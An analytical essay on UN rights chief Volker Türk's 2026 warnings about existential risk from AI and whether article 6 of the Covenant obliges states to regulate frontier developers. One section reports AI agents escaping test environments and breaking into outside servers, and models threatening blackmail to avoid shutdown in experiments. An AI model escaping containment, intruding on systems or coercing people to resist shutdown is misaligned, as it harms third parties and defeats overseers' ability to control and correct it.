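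Due diligence suits large-scale risk in one respect. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe, judged by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. Extinction would come first by all three measures. But a company has to identify a harm before it can rank it, usually by consulting the people affected and looking at what has gone wrong before, and neither helps much with a catastrophe that has no precedent. Each company can also examine its own product carefully and still miss a danger that comes from all of them racing to release more powerful ones. Only governments are in a position to deal with that danger.

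In July 2026, on the second day of the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, Türk made his last major statement on AI before his warning that September. He began by saying that new drugs go through clinical trials and regulatory review that can take 10 to 15 years, that many fail, and that mistakes still happen. "Are we taking the same care with artificial intelligence?" he asked, according to the automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*. He had made a shorter version of the comparison in New Delhi.

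The analogy puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the technology, as Heyns had done. Türk also used it to answer the complaint that regulation stifles innovation, saying that people trust medicines, cars and aircraft because of safety standards. His proposals were milder than the analogy suggests. He called for human rights due diligence, impact assessments, transparency and protection of personal data, but not for a public authority to approve each AI system before it went on sale. At the same session, Canada's ambassador, David Lametti, described something closer to drug approval, a proposed law requiring companies to show that a chatbot was safe before children could use it.

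Drug trials are also a poor model for testing the most extreme dangers. Researchers give a drug to a limited number of volunteers, count the injuries and stop if there are too many. Engineers cannot test for catastrophes this way, because some would have to happen during the test. They would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how a system behaves in a closed setting, and then argue about whether it would behave the same way outside.

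Most of the speech was about familiar harms, including surveillance, disinformation, bias and harm to children. But Türk also noted growing support for oversight of the security risks from powerful AI systems, including their use in cyber operations and war, where automated decisions "can mean life or death". He said that human oversight must not be a rubber stamp and requires an identified person with the authority, competence, time and independence to alter or even stop a system. This standard is stricter than anything in the Council's resolutions up to 2023, which do not define "human oversight", but it assumes that the system can still be stopped.

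## September to December 2026: the High Commissioner warns of existential risk

Türk gave a much starker warning on 7 September 2026, two months after comparing AI with new medicines, when he opened the Council's autumn session. Most of his half-hour speech was about wars, repression, inequality and discrimination, but he also warned that advanced AI might be an existential risk to humanity, a concern he said he shared with people inside the industry. He added that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to stop them turning it off, "is AI that is too powerful".

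Türk called for "cast iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI "before it is too late". At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to agree on red lines, which The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) explained as things the technology should never be permitted to do. Including the supply chains would presumably bring in countries that make AI chips, even if they have no leading AI company. He also wanted independent verification and much closer security cooperation within the industry. He did not say where the red lines should be, what the verifiers would check or who would appoint them.

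These were all recommendations, and the passage on AI did not mention the right to life or any legal duty. The UN's edited version of the speech, UNOG Newsroom's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, kept the demands but left out the sentences about existential risk and AI that is "too powerful". A government could support the demands without believing that AI might end humanity. For example, it could support independent checks because it was worried about cyberattacks.

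Türk complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI, but he did not name any company or executive. He also raised his older concerns again, asking the Council to consider AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment.

### The incidents behind the speech

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from the offline environment where the company was testing them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Nightly reported in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* that a spokeswoman for Türk's office cited the incident as a sign that the abilities of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) were advancing faster than the safeguards. Also in July, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had escaped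 from test environments and gained access to the live systems of three organisations, Gizmodo reported.

The remark about blackmail seems to refer to research Anthropic published in 2025. In the experiments, models worked as assistants in fictional companies and learned that someone planned to shut them down or replace them. Many threatened to reveal that person's affair. No real person was blackmailed, so the July break-ins are stronger evidence of what AI systems do outside a laboratory.

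The break-ins show that developers can lose control of an AI system before they release it, so a regulator that examined only finished products would have acted too late to prevent them. But the incidents are much weaker evidence of a threat to humanity, because to cause extinction, a system would also need a way to kill people on a vast scale and defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

Türk's remark about AI that is "too powerful" would not work well as a legal standard. Whether a system escapes depends on the strength of the test environment as well as on the system, so a fairly modest model could escape from a badly built one. A stronger model might not escape, because it had no reason to or because it detected that it was being tested. The standard would also identify a dangerous system only after it had escaped.

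### The open letter of 14 September

A week after Türk promised the Council that he would write to AI companies, he sent an open letter to them and to governments. By then the public argument about AI had intensified. On 8 September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. An employee who stayed at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026).

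Türk wrote that the race towards more powerful AI was "a step change towards greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives". He said unchecked development threatened the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security. According to *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), a UN News report republished by Global Issues, self-regulation by companies was "nowhere near sufficient" to address the harm AI was already doing or to prevent advanced systems from getting around human safeguards.

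The letter was more specific than the speech about what governments should do. Türk asked the countries that host frontier AI companies to require those companies to report serious incidents, to verify what their models can do, and to make human rights due diligence mandatory. He wrote that these few states had "a particular obligation" to require responsible conduct and hold companies accountable. He said Chinese and American companies were the leaders and asked for common standards, so that competition between countries would not "encourage a race to the bottom".

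"Obligation" is a stronger word than any he had used about AI in the speech. It fits OHCHR's June report, which, according to CADE's summary, *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, said that states must regulate private companies throughout the AI industry, including developers. "Particular" is also reasonable, since a state can do more about a company on its own territory than about one abroad. Whether the obligation is a legal one still depends on the argument from the Covenant or another source of law.

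Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei wanted companies to keep developing AI but allow enough time for safeguards to catch up. He also wanted outside evaluation of models and more coordination between companies and between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. Türk welcomed the proposal but said that governments must urgently regulate as well. He wrote that no company should decide by itself "which risks the world must accept".

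This answer is partly about legitimacy, because even if every company made the right choice, the people who bear the risk would have had no say in it. It is also practical, because a company can leave a voluntary agreement when a competitor gets ahead, whereas a government can impose penalties. But governments compete too, and one could abandon its own rules when a rival gets ahead, which is presumably why Türk wanted the United States and China to align theirs.

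### Companies, campaigners and the Council

Later in September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said in essays, on social media and in speeches to the UN that the most advanced American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. They were not replying to Türk, but their call for independent testing overlaps with his demand for independent verification. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026) suggested that the companies also stood to gain, because they were preparing to sell shares to the public and hoped to influence the rules before the US midterm elections.

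This is awkward for Türk, who relied on the judgement of industry insiders in the same passage in which he accused the industry's leaders of holding too much power. Executives may exaggerate how powerful their products are, or favour rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. But the objection applies less to employees, since those who resign over the danger usually give up money. The July incidents also happened regardless of why the companies disclosed them.

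Some campaigners wanted more than Türk did. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records a call to halt frontier AI altogether. This is closer to Heyns's proposal for autonomous weapons than to Türk's red lines, which would let development continue as long as nobody crossed them.

Governments brought competing proposals on AI to the Council's autumn session, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Bangladesh led the Council's first resolution devoted to AI, which followed in October. The timing does not show that the Council endorsed Türk's warning, since governments can agree on an AI resolution that deals only with present harms, as the AI paragraphs in the 2023 resolution did.

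### What Türk meant by "existential"

Türk may have meant existential risk as researchers define it, which is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future, or he may have meant more loosely that AI could do very serious damage to the way people live. The difference matters because a society can recover from a failed power grid or a corrupted election, but not from extinction.

The wording of the speech favours the narrow reading. Türk spoke of a risk "to humanity" and said that he shared the concerns of insiders, many of whom have explicitly mentioned extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which the heads of three leading AI companies signed in 2023, is one example. Coxon's warning was just as explicit, but Türk cannot have had it in mind because it came the day after the speech. His examples of systems that escape or resist being turned off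 also support the narrow reading, because such systems are what worry researchers who think that people could permanently lose control of AI.

Not every insider is so clear. Fortune (2026) called the language of a July 2026 letter from AI company employees "notably careful and slightly vague". And when journalists asked what the risks were, the spokeswoman for Türk's office gave much milder examples, saying that failures of powerful AI systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) lists disruption to services, communications and democratic systems. These disruptions would not end humanity unless they were far worse than the spokeswoman described.

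The letter also fits the loose reading somewhat better. It describes a risk "to every aspect of our lives", which would be an odd way to describe extinction, and it mentions privacy, which would be an odd right to raise if the main fear was human extinction. But Türk also wrote of "irreversible change" that would affect "generations of humanity to come". UN News summarised him as saying that AI safety means more than ensuring that AI does not destroy humanity, which implies that preventing such destruction is at least part of it.

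Türk's sentence in the speech most plausibly covered extinction, because he adopted other people's concern and that was their concern. In the letter he seems to have used "existential" for a wider range of dangers, of which extinction was the most severe. The spokeswoman's examples do not contradict this, since she may have chosen the dangers that were easiest to explain, but they suggest that the office had not settled on a definition. Türk did not say how likely the worst outcome was, and "could pose" is compatible with a chance of one in three or one in a million.

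### Does the right to life require states to act?

To show that states are breaking the law if they ignore a warning about extinction, someone has to connect the danger to article 6 of the Covenant and the duty to protect life that the Human Rights Committee described in General Comment 36. The argument needs four premises, and Türk has asserted some of them more clearly than others.

| Premise | What Türk has said |
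|---|---|
| Advanced AI is a reasonably foreseeable threat to everyone's life | Asserted in part: AI "could pose an existential risk", and its unchecked development threatens the right to life |
| The state has jurisdiction over the developer | Asserted: states that host frontier companies have "a particular obligation" |
| The state could take reasonable measures to reduce the threat | Asserted: incident reporting, verification and mandatory due diligence |
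| The state has failed to take them | Implied in general terms: "where is the action?" |

If all four are true, the state is violating article 6 even before anyone dies. Türk did not draw that conclusion in the speech.

Foreseeability is the hardest premise to establish. Governments have heard the warnings, but a warning alone does not make a danger reasonably foreseeable. In the gas tank example, the inspectors could see the valves corroding, whereas AI experts are predicting how systems that do not yet exist will behave, and they disagree with one another.

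The Committee has been cautious even about dangers that scientists understand much better than those of AI. Ioane Teitiota, from the Pacific island state of Kiribati, complained that New Zealand had endangered his life by sending him back there, because the rising sea might make the country uninhabitable. In 2019 the Committee accepted that the danger was serious but found no violation, partly because the 10 to 15 years he had mentioned left time for Kiribati and other countries to act. A government could also argue that there is still time to act on AI. The comparison is imperfect, though, because New Zealand was relying on another state to protect people from the sea, while a state that hosts an AI developer would be relying on action that it was itself failing to take.

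The argument can hold even if the probability is disputed. On one common view of due diligence, the worse a harm would be, the less likely it has to be before a state must take precautions. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, took this view in its 2001 articles on preventing harm across borders, which cover a "low probability" of disastrous harm. Those articles are about physical damage from hazardous activities and are not a human rights treaty, but the same reasoning applies here.

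About 8 billion people are alive. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, the expected number of deaths is 800 million. If it is one in a million, as a sceptic might estimate, the expected number is 8,000. No court uses such a calculation as a test, but even 8,000 expected deaths would justify a light requirement, such as making companies report serious incidents. They would not justify stopping the development of general-purpose AI, because people would lose its medical and economic benefits.

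A workable rule would have to require some evidence beyond speculation, because otherwise anyone could invent a tiny chance of a huge disaster and demand action on it. The break-ins in July and the public risk estimates from people who build the systems probably meet a low standard of that kind. They do not show that extinction is likely, and a tribunal that required a "real" risk in the ordinary sense could reasonably find them insufficient.

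A state plainly has jurisdiction over a company that operates on its territory, but the Committee and the United States disagree about which people the state must protect. The Committee includes some people abroad, while the United States has long maintained that the Covenant protects only people who are both on its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. This dispute matters less than usual in the case of extinction, because the state's own residents would be among the dead.

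The gap is bigger for China, which signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Of the two countries that Türk identified as leading the field, the treaty therefore binds only the United States. Lawyers could argue that China has a similar duty under customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally, but it would be much harder to show that those rules require a state to regulate AI developers in any particular way.

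**Available measures.** In mid-2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two of its models for several weeks, and it forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models, Fortune reported. OHCHR's June report recommended that states prohibit or refrain from using some AI systems where serious risks cannot be effectively reduced, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.

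Türk's demand for "cast iron guarantees" goes beyond article 6, which requires states to exercise due diligence but does not require them to prevent every disaster. Nobody knows how to guarantee the behaviour of an advanced AI system, so the demand, taken literally, would amount to a ban.

A government could also object that its own rules would achieve nothing if developers elsewhere carried on, or would make things worse if less careful ones took the lead. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar argument from Switzerland in 2024, in a climate case about the right to private and family life, and held that each state has its own share of responsibility. But a country's greenhouse gas cuts always help a little, whereas a pause by one AI company might only change who builds the dangerous system first. The objection is therefore fairly strong against a unilateral halt but weak against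 incident reporting or outside checks, which take a careful company little time. It is also a reason for states to negotiate.

Whether a state has failed to act has to be judged country by country. Türk praised the European Commission for its steps on the accountability of online platforms and South Korea for its governance of AI. The American record in the summer of 2026 was mixed. The government had intervened forcefully, but with "few rules or transparency", in Fortune's words. A law and an authority that check every dangerous model would be closer to what General Comment 36 requires for hazardous industries than blocking a model now and then.

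Even if the argument is sound, it would be difficult to bring before the Committee. In 2006 the Committee refused to consider a complaint by more than 2,000 Dutch citizens about their government's position on nuclear weapons, because they could not show that a violation of their right to life had happened or was imminent. When a threat affects everyone, it is hard for any one person to qualify as a victim. Neither the United States nor China has accepted the procedure for individual complaints. The Committee could still ask the United States, when it next reviews how the country is carrying out the Covenant, what the government has done about the risks that American AI companies describe.
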